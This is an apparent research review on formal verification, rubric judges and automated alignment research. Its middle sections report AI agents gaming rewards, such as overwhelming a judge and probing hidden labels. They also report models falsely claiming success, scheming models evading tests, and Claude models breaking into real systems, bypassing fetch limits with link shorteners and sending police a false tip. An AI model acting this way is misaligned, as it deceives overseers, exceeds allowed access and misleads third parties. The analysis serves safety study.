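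For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation judged whether work by an AI model or by a human professional better met the request, without being told which was which. They considered style, format and relevance as well as correctness. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The Dafny training run described earlier made about 200,000 verifier calls. One expert would need about 100 working years to make that many comparisons at an hour each.

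The experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so no formal specification of "better" could match every expert's preferences. The tasks may still have a standard of acceptable work, because two graders can accept both deliverables and still prefer different ones. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the human figure but far below what people expect of a proof checker.

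These tasks are more clearly defined than ordinary professional work. The prompt contains all the context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is.

Models have improved quickly without formal specifications for this work. In the original test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report from August, gives a win rate of 78.8% for its team of agents. But a preferred deliverable may still be wrong, and other tests are harder. On *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests professional workbooks, the best model in September, Gemini 4 Argon, passed on 38.3% of its attempts.

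Checking takes time even when AI does the work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses OpenAI's figures of 404 minutes for an expert to do a task and 109 minutes to review the result. If an expert reviews every output, even an AI that works instantly can make the process at most 404/109 ≈ 3.7 times as fast.

### Rubrics and model judges

Since expert grading is far too slow for training, developers mostly use a language model as the judge, often with a rubric written for the particular task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual calculation. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The judge sets gₖ to 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

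R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|,

where Σ₊ adds up the desirable criteria and Σ₋ the undesirable ones.

Suppose a rubric for drafting a lease gives 3 points for naming the parties, 3 for stating the rent, 4 for including a legally required notice and −5 for citing a law that doesn't exist. A draft that omits the notice but cites no nonexistent laws scores (3 + 3 + 5)/15 ≈ 0.73. A blank page scores 5/15 ≈ 0.33 because it also gets the 5 points for avoiding false citations. This is the empty-list problem again, though here the blank page scores less than an honest attempt.

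Rubrics greatly extend what trainers can reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a project that combined program-checked rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions and got better results than with either alone. The two kinds of reward could also be combined within a single task. For example, a bookkeeping model could be rewarded only if it proved that the books balance, and a judge could then score how well it chose the account codes.

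The main weakness is that a model in training can learn to fool the judge. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test environment for AI agents, reports that an agent rewarded partly by a language-model judge learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers. The code overwhelmed the judge, which then accepted wrong answers. An extra check on style stopped the exploit.

Researchers are getting better at anticipating such failures. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how models learn to exploit them during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which known flaws of a judge a model will exploit, so that trainers can screen judges before training. Such screening is useful, but it covers only flaws that someone has already identified. People can at least read the conditions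 that a formal specification sets for an output, whereas nobody can write down everything that a model judge would accept.

### Share of tasks and share of value

The share of tasks covered is a poor guide to economic value. Even the share of hours gives an hour spent on a compiler, a cryptographic library or a chip the same weight as any other, though a huge amount of other work depends on them. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate a task's value by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median wage. This is better for comparing ordinary jobs but still doesn't account for how many people use the result.

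Reuse also affects whether a formal specification is worth its cost. A specification of a tax form can serve everyone who files the form, so even an expensive one may pay for itself. A contract for a single business deal would need its own specification, which might cost more than hiring a lawyer to write the contract.

Bottlenecks reduce the value of automating only part of a job. Suppose AI did all of the 16.8% of work that is digital and rule-following instantly and for free. If the remaining work took as long as before, the same people could get through at most

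1 / (1 − 0.168) ≈ 1.20

times as much, a gain of 20%. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, add that studies based on tasks may overstate AI's effect on whole occupations, because they leave out parts of job performance such as adapting to change.

Formal checks may matter more than these shares suggest where AI produces more than people can review. In Gan's model, a program can check a share m of the work and people have to check the rest. If m is 0.2 and reviewers have time for half of the rest, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the output is checked. If AI doubles the volume and reviewers have no more time, the checked share falls to 40%. If m is 1, the checked share stays at 100% however much AI produces.

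## Which alignment tasks a proof checker can grade

Alignment work means making AI models behave as their developers intend and judging whether they do. A proof checker can grade some of this work, such as a proof that a sandbox cuts a model off from the internet, but not a judgment about whether a model that answered honestly in every test will stay honest in use.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and three kinds of research

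*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows the alignment researcher Jan Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on them. Working out what a paper's results imply is a fuzzy task. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to grade. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exact criteria for it. Bowkis and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

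In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Normal science also involves designing and interpreting experiments, but further experiments expose many of the mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people can only think and argue, and they never see the answer.

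| Alignment task | Kind of work | What could grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a limit on a small network's error rate | Mathematics | A proof checker |
| Prove that a sandbox blocks network access | Software verification | A proof checker |
| Make a model score better on a deception benchmark | Improving a number | The benchmark |
| Explain why a training method reduced deception | Normal science | Further experiments, interpreted by experts |
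| Decide whether the benchmark really measures deception | Largely conceptual | Expert judgment |
| Estimate the chance that a new model is safe | Partly conceptual | Expert judgment, though a checker can confirm the arithmetic |

Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, and is fairly optimistic about automating it because people have a good record of evaluating physics and biology. Mathematical checks partly explain that record, but Carlsmith considers them less central to alignment research than experiments are.

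Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic, partly because tasks that look well defined involve many judgment calls. An agent that searches for a model's bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results. Physicists make such calls too, and in the 19th century most of them wrongly believed that light travels through an invisible "aether". The mistake did little harm, and later experiments and theory corrected it. But if researchers wrongly judge a powerful AI model to be safe, its developer may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

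### Overall safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to check the next. The plan's final product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If researchers assign a 1% chance of scheming to each of many agents, about one in a hundred of those agents should turn out to be scheming.

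Two tasks in producing the estimate are especially hard to supervise. The first is choosing what to measure. Researchers rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models with deliberately planted flaws, and probes of a network's internal workings, because they can't give a powerful agent a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does. A program can count how many lies a model told in 1,000 test conversations, but someone has to judge whether the tests resemble the situations in which lying would benefit the model.

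The second is combining the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest an agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of what drives its behaviour. If that theory is wrong, all ten can fail together, even if none contains any other mistake.

Errors can survive review even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. When reviewers' approval determines the reward, training removes only the errors that reviewers catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as putting a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, where the model under test can see the name. Agents with the same weights and training data are also likely to repeat one another's errors.

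Some evidence supports the premise that models produce misleading work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These errors were easy to catch, though. No one has tested whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research. In one experiment that the paper proposes to help settle this, a team would have an agent hide errors in a set of papers, and another team would try to find them.

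### Three tests with one blind spot

Suppose researchers have three tests for scheming, each of which misses a scheming model 10% of the time. If the tests err independently, the chance that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

Now suppose that 9% of scheming models recognise any artificial test and behave well in it. All three tests miss those models. Each test also misses 1.1% of the others, so its total miss rate is still 10%. But the chance that all three miss is now

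0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011³ ≈ 9%.

The difference matters a great deal for the final estimate. Say the researchers start with a 20% chance that a model is scheming, the tests never raise a false alarm, and the model passes all three. If the misses are independent, the chance of scheming falls to

(0.2 × 0.001) / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8) ≈ 0.025%.

With the shared blind spot, the probability that the model is unsafe falls only to about 2.2%, nearly 90 times higher than if the tests were independent. Seven more tests of the same kind would hardly change that probability, but someone who assumed independence would be almost certain that the model was safe.

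Lean could check every step of this calculation. The 9% is an assumption about the world, like the vehicle's braking rate in an earlier example. It is harder to measure than the braking rate because nobody has a collection of undetected scheming models to count.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for such judgments. A trainer can reward easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. Proofs could be among the easier tasks, but the trainer would still need a way to grade the harder ones to check whether the skill had carried over. The alternative is scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they could not reliably judge on their own, often by splitting it into smaller questions. In one version, two AI models debate a claim until a person has to settle only a single disputed point. A checker could verify the debate's purely logical steps, but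 some of the remaining questions would be fuzzy, such as how much people can learn about a real model from an experiment on a deliberately flawed one. Existing methods also have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated.

### What researchers have proved about neural networks

Some claims about networks are precise enough to prove, but researchers have proved the most ambitious ones, which cover everything a network does, only for tiny networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had a single layer and lacked some standard components. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

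One way to prove such a figure is to run the network on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs. This is infeasible for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words or word fragments gives 10²⁰ possible inputs of length four.

Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by working out how the networks did the task. A network gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copied the number it attended to most. For these networks, the team could prove that a correct answer on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, guarantees a correct answer on the full input. This left a program far fewer cases to check. The team then tried proofs that used more of its explanation of the network and less computation.

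| Proof | Calculations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof requires about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third reduces computation by another factor of 16 but loses 25 points. Some of the shorter proofs gave a correct but useless guarantee of only about 0.0003% accuracy.

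The bounds are loose because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Each part of the network contains small irregularities that look like noise. In practice they mostly cancel, but without knowing why, Gross and colleagues had to allow for them all adding up. The team suspects that larger networks often have no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

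Compact proofs could still provide a formal reward for one kind of alignment research, explaining how a network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to test any such explanation, since a better one gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof. A trainer could fix the amount of computation and reward an AI researcher for raising the proved accuracy. But the method needs a formal measure of performance, which exists for a task like outputting the largest number but not for being honest.

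Claims about larger models are much weaker. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issues certificates for three language models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. For each block of the network, a certificate records how closely a substitute reproduces the block's output on a set of test prompts. In the experiments, the substitutes had the same weights as the original blocks, so a close match showed that two implementations of the same network agreed, not how the network worked. One of the GPT-2 tests used only two prompts.

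Andric also proved a theorem in Lean that extends the comparison from single blocks to a whole network. If the substitute for block i is off by at most εᵢ on every input, and block j magnifies differences by at most a factor Lⱼ, then the total error is at most

Σᵢ εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ over all later blocks).

With 20 blocks and an error of 0.001 in each, the limit is 0.02 if no block magnifies differences. If every block can double them, the limit is more than 1,000. Andric measured the errors only on test prompts and could not prove that real blocks don't magnify differences, so the theorem gives no guarantee for other inputs.

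Other proofs cover all inputs close to a given one. For example, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a transformer keeps attending to the same parts of its input when the input changes slightly. This is useful for checking an explanation, but it doesn't show how the model behaves in a completely different conversation.

Better tools cannot remove every limit. To guarantee that a model trained on short inputs will handle inputs of any length, we need to know how long the training examples must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate this length for transformers in general. An algorithm can calculate it for transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real computers do, but the required length can be exponentially large.

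### Proofs about the software around a model

Proving properties of the software that contains a model is far easier than proving properties of the model itself. The proof can hold for any output the model produces, so it gets no harder as the model grows. The seL4 microkernel and Amazon's Cedar, described earlier, show that proofs about this kind of security software are practical.

Four recent incidents show why they would help. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real computer systems belonging to other organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the open internet. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had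 Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access.

A proof that no traffic can leave the test environment would cover every run, so nobody would have to read the transcripts. It would have to cover the configuration as well as the software, because correct software can still carry out a faulty configuration. The specification "no traffic leaves" also needs no interpretation. Specifications become difficult when people want a model to use the internet but only in acceptable ways, because someone has to interpret "acceptable".

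### Automated researchers graded by a number

Much alignment research has a numerical score and no proof. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working on a problem that resembles people supervising an AI model smarter than they are. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which were often wrong. Their score was the "performance gap recovered":

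(trained model − weak model) / (model trained on correct labels − weak model).

On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model would reach with correct labels. This took five days and cost about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. For example, if the weak model scored 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, recovering 0.97 of the gap would mean scoring 79.4%.

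The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- They found shortcuts in the data, for example that the most common answer to a maths problem is usually right.
- They tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden labels.
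- They ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they no longer needed the weak model's labels.

A proof that the scoring program calculated the score correctly would have stopped none of this.

Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' ideas on new datasets. The best one worked for both maths and code, and the other worked only for maths. The team also tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The agents made real progress on the small models, but 0.97 overstates how much of it carries over.

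In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery, without seeing the test questions. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks they hadn't optimised for. These methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

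The benchmarks still determined what counted as success. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their methods didn't generalise. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but that check could miss a drop of about 11 points. The winning methods made all ten models worse at following instructions. Agents also have no score to improve for a kind of bad behaviour if nobody has built a benchmark for it.

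Leike (2026), a co-author of the April study, wrote that "most alignment research is not very crisp". The team chose to study weak supervision partly because progress on it could help agents with this fuzzier work. Carlsmith similarly argues that automated experiments could test many ways of evaluating conceptual research. Both hopes depend on methods that work when the correct labels are unknown, but the evidence so far comes from tasks with known labels.

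### Writing a rule against working around restrictions

"Do not work around a restriction" sounds much easier to specify than "be safe". In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that such a rule might be expected to prevent:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
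- reaching data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages

Consider the last one. Suppose the tool may open only addresses on an approved list A. For a record t of everything the agent requested, a first specification is

for every request r in t, address(r) ∈ A.

If the list of approved sites includes a link-shortening service, the agent can create a short link that leads anywhere and still meet the specification. Requiring every redirect to stay on the list fixes this, and programmers could prove that the tool enforces that rule. But an approved web archive may hold a copy of a blocked page. The specification could also forbid any text that comes from a blocked page, but then the agent couldn't read a newspaper article that quotes one.

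| Proposed rule | What it wrongly allows | What it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Request only approved addresses | A short link to a blocked page | Useful pages missing from the list |
| Follow redirects only to approved addresses | A copy in an approved archive | Useful pages missing from the list |
| Read nothing that comes from a blocked page | Other workarounds, such as running commands on a server | A news article that quotes the page |
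| Use only access tokens issued to the agent | Paid data that a faulty site reveals without a token | A public token that every visitor's browser sends |
| Never submit a form | Commands hidden in an ordinary page request | Search boxes and bookings |

Each rule is precise, but none defines what counts as a restriction. A server with a security flaw accepts the attacker's command, so a specification taken from its code would permit the attack. What is restricted depends on what the owner intended. With access tokens, this may be unclear even to experts, because some websites put a token in their public pages on purpose and others do so by mistake.

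Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms to send a police department a false tip about a homicide, which began "I may have information regarding this case", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The form invited tips from the public, so it placed no technical restriction on who could send one. The tip was wrong because it was false and could have misled an investigation. A rule against claiming to have witnessed a crime would cover it, but a program would need a language model to recognise such claims, so the reward would no longer be formal.

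Partial rules are still useful. Engineers could stop an agent from sending anything to websites outside a short list, and prove that the software enforces this. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That rule is easy to specify, but Anthropic can no longer use those evaluations to see how a model behaves on the real internet. Using a list of partial rules as a training reward would favour whichever workaround the list leaves out.

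### A claimed proof that nobody can fully specify harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that such gaps are unavoidable. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I the information in a specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the true classification is, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that whenever harm is "external" to the specification,

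I(O; I) < H(O).

The proof is by contradiction. O is external, so it contains information that isn't in I, but a complete specification would contain all the information in O.

The first step assumes the conclusion. By definition,

I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I),

where H(O | I) is the uncertainty that remains once the specification is known. The theorem therefore holds exactly when some uncertainty remains, which is what it means for a specification to be incomplete. Being external in the ordinary sense doesn't guarantee this. A tossed coin is external to the notebook in which someone records the result, but an accurate record removes all the uncertainty. The two-clause sorting specification likewise captures what people want from a sorted list, although their wishes exist outside it.

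Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, where higher is safer. But mutual information doesn't change when the labels are swapped, so a specification that labeled every harmful action harmless and every harmless action harmful would get a perfect score of 1. One that prohibited every action would score 0, although it would never permit harm.

A better argument in the paper is that no single specification of harm can match everyone's view, because people disagree about which choices do less harm. For example, a hospital with limited resources might have to choose between treating one badly injured patient and treating five with moderate injuries. Young offers this argument as support for a conjecture, and admits that the main proof depends on assumptions that others could challenge. A hospital could still adopt a rule, as a legislature does when it sets a deadline,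 but the rule would completely specify only the hospital's policy, not harm.

Even if the theorem holds and no formal reward can capture "avoid harm" exactly, S, the set of actions that the specification accepts, could still lie entirely inside W, the set that people find acceptable. Every accepted action would then be harmless, though some harmless actions would be rejected. Young's own advice is to build systems that operate safely despite incomplete specifications. A sandbox without network access, for example, prevents false police tips without anyone having to define harm, but it also prevents true ones.

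## Whether formal rewards speed up capabilities more than safety

Cheap and reliable grading gives AI developers a reason to do more training on the tasks that have it. This raises a worry about formal rewards that would remain even if no model ever cheated:

1. Training improves most the skills that trainers can grade reliably.
2. The work that proof checkers can grade is mostly mathematics and engineering.
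3. Skills learned from that work help people build more capable AI in general.
4. The judgment that alignment research depends on improves less.
5. So formal rewards speed up AI capabilities more than they speed up safety.

Earlier sections support the claim about mathematics and engineering, although some safety work, such as proving that a sandbox isolates a model, can also be formally graded. The other premises need more evidence.

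### Training with and without an exact check

Training can work well without a reliable grader. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the reward separately. Some copies earned a reward when their final answer matched the stored correct answer. A learned reward model that never saw the correct answers scored the other copies.

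| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Maths problems, answer matching | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved maths and code about as much as training on maths problems with answer matching, and it improved open-ended answers far more. Answer matching scored slightly higher on the hardest competition problems, at 14.3% against 11.7%.

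The last column is harder to interpret because a language model judged the open-ended answers. The rise from 4.3 to 61.2 shows that the trained model learned to write answers that such a judge scores highly, and those answers may have faults that the judge can't detect. So a better version of the first premise is that training improves whatever the grader measures, and only a reliable grader ensures that the improvement is real.

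The results are worse on harder fuzzy tasks. Leike (2026) writes in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's research on supervising such tasks made little progress in 2025, despite months of effort. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks Anthropic has labels for don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning.

### Skills that carry over from mathematics

Maths training improves some other skills. Training on Yin and colleagues' maths problems raised the coding score by 24 points, even though the problems involved almost no programming. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar pattern in a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy of the model with rewards for correct answers to maths problems and another to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems.

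| Test | Before training | Rewards for correct answers | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Imitation made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while reinforcement learning did not. Huan and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning changes a model less. On maths problems, reinforcement learning mainly changed how the model used connecting words such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task. The large gain in planning probably came partly from learning to answer in the expected form, since both trained copies of the model showed it.

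In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) used a reward closer to a formal one. They took theorems and removed one condition from each to make false statements. For example, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", and the counterexample is 2. They trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples, and a short program written for each statement checked its answers. The model's success rate rose from 30% to 50%.

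The training also affected whether the model could recognise a true theorem, and the effect depended on the method:

| Training | Counterexamples found | True theorems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% |
| Imitating counterexamples | 35% | 0% |
| Then rewards with partial credit | 50% | 34% |
| Then rewards for the outcome only | 50% | 65% |

Every statement in the training data was false, so the model that imitated counterexamples learned to produce a counterexample for any statement. The two kinds of reward led to equal success on the graded task but very different judgment on the ungraded one, so a trainer who looked only at the graded task would have missed the difference.

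The same training raised the model's score on ordinary maths problems from 13% to 65%, but much of that gain came from learning the answer format. Yin and colleagues' model, also a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored 71.6% on the same problems before any training.

A model can also use formal checks while it reasons. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to test its own steps with logic solvers and other programs. It averaged 51.9 on six tests of logic, maths and science, compared with 37.0 for a model trained on the same problems without these checks. The gap overstates how much formal rewards would help, because the reward depended mainly on the final answer and the model could still use the solvers during the tests.

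None of these four experiments rewarded a model for proofs that a proof checker had accepted, and all used models far smaller than the best ones. They still make it likely that formal rewards would improve other tasks with clear answers. The evidence is weaker for open-ended work. Yin and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers. It scored 30.3 on open-ended requests, almost the same as their own maths-trained model.

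### Why strong transfer cuts both ways

If skills from formal tasks don't carry over, formal rewards will produce models that are excellent at proving theorems and programming but not much better at other work. That would support the complaint that formal rewards are narrow, but it would also limit how much they speed up AI in general. If the skills do carry over, formal rewards are more useful but also more dangerous, because a model could get better at planning and science without getting better at judging whether another model is safe.

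Even narrow skills can speed up AI. Chlipala, one of CryptOpt's developers, points out in *Safe recursive self improvement with verified compilers* that better compilers reduce the hardware that AI needs. Compiler optimisation is also among the easiest kinds of work to reward formally. Cheaper computing helps safety researchers too, but most of the benefit will probably go to whoever spends the most on AI.

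The order in which problems get solved matters more than whether alignment research speeds up at all. Suppose that, at the current pace, AI will become too powerful for today's alignment methods in six years, and researchers will have better methods in five. If AI makes capabilities research twice as fast and alignment research 1.5 times as fast, AI will become too powerful for today's methods in three years, but the better methods will take about 3.3. Alignment research would have to become more than about 1.67 times as fast to finish first.

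If both became twice as fast, alignment would still finish first, but its lead would shrink from a year to six months. Companies and governments would have less time to adopt the new methods.

### Fast feedback and safe feedback

Chlipala argues that a proof gives a search for better programs much faster feedback than natural selection gets, because it covers every situation before anyone runs the program. Natural selection takes an animal's whole life to test it, and the test covers only the life that animal happened to lead. Chlipala hopes proofs will improve capabilities and safety together, since each new version can come with a proof that it still has the properties people want.

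Compilers show how this could work. Suppose a compiler provably preserves the behaviour of every program it translates. Since the compiler is itself a program, the proof also applies when it translates its own code. By induction, the result is still correct after any number of rounds. The verified compiler CakeML can already compile itself.

A correct program can still do harm that its specification allows. Chlipala gives the example of an email server that may list messages in any order. The server could meet that specification and still use the order of an employee's messages to reveal what is in the boss's inbox. He suggests that designers write a list of safe behaviours and let the system choose one. This is practical for an email server, but for a general AI system, someone would have to know which behaviours are safe.

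*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) argues that capabilities researchers can get fairly safe feedback on real outcomes, while alignment researchers may not be able to. A developer could train an AI system to increase the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, then a whole company. Each step measures the goal more directly and risks more money, but even the last would give a reckless company some useful feedback. Developers can also grade fuzzy tasks, such as judging research ideas, by waiting to see whether the ideas improve benchmark scores.

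Nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the model. Griffin, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, compares the problem to testing a drug. A petri dish test is safe but may mislead, and the more informative test, on a patient, may kill the patient. He claims that the results of automated capabilities research can usually be measured safely, but not that automating the research is safe.

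Checking a proof is about as safe as feedback can be, but the specification and the world model limit how direct that feedback is. It also provides almost no evidence about whether an AI model would misuse power.

Griffin's argument is weaker for today's models, because people can observe many of their failures without much danger. For example, the AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human ideas for reducing bad behaviour. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. But the study deliberately left out tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

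Griffin thinks a lot depends on how far such work generalises to AI systems that are much more capable than people. If capabilities grow smoothly, researchers can test each method on a slightly stronger model before they have to rely on it. If capabilities jump suddenly, researchers may have no safe way to test the methods that matter most.

Formal checks may also improve models' judgment indirectly, by supplying labels for training. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes using Lean to label each step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then training models to judge such proofs. These models outperformed models trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes a similar method that uses a logic solver and the proof assistant Isabelle. Better judges of mathematical arguments would help with some alignment theory,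 but neither paper shows that this training also makes models better at judging experiments or safety assessments.

### Wehner's forecast

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (Wehner, 2026) tries to forecast which kinds of AI research will speed up first. Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors. A higher score means that AI should speed up the area more easily. He combined his own scores with those of three AI models, giving his own more weight. The table averages his scores for each group.

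| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Little risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Economic incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** |

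Wehner concludes that most capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. The main exception is improving the algorithms for a model's initial training, which needs so much computing power that extra labour helps less. Software that turns models into agents scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04.

Feedback accounts for nearly all of the difference. If safety research had feedback as clear as capabilities research has, and nothing else changed, the gap would fall from 1.24 points to about 0.06. This supports Wehner's advice to make more safety problems measurable. Formal rewards would help where a good specification exists, but alignment theory scored only 1.4 for feedback even though much of it is mathematical. A proof checker can confirm a theorem about AI, but someone has to judge whether the theorem is useful for understanding real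 models.

The forecast is rough. Wehner spent about a week on it and says the results are sensitive to the weights. For example, halving the weight on computing power would widen the gap to about 2.1 points. A commenter also objected that the chosen areas assume today's kind of language model. If progress required another kind, capabilities research might depend more on new ideas.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating alignment research, but he accepts that capabilities research may well be easier to automate. He hopes AI can do a huge amount of the alignment research that experiments and formal methods can evaluate, and that this work will help people automate the rest.

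### Verified programs in place of neural networks

Tegmark proposes using increasingly powerful networks to write verified programs, then deploying only those programs rather than the networks themselves. He says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the method as code and then verify it, rather than put him at the controls.

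On this plan, progress in vericoding is also progress in safety, because it makes the dangerous networks less necessary. Tegmark's group is applying the approach to the messaging app Signal. But the plan depends on his conjecture that more intelligent systems can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. He supports it by noting that cats can't program at all, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. The comparison is suggestive, but people still can't write down how they recognise a face, and a superintelligence might also have many skills it can't express as a program anyone could specify.

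In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified tools but doubts that these tools can replace general AI systems. He expects ordinary software to remain worse than machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people would keep using neural networks for those tasks and would still have to make them safe. He also thinks it would be easy to turn a tool into an agent, because someone could use the tool to find the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and repeat.

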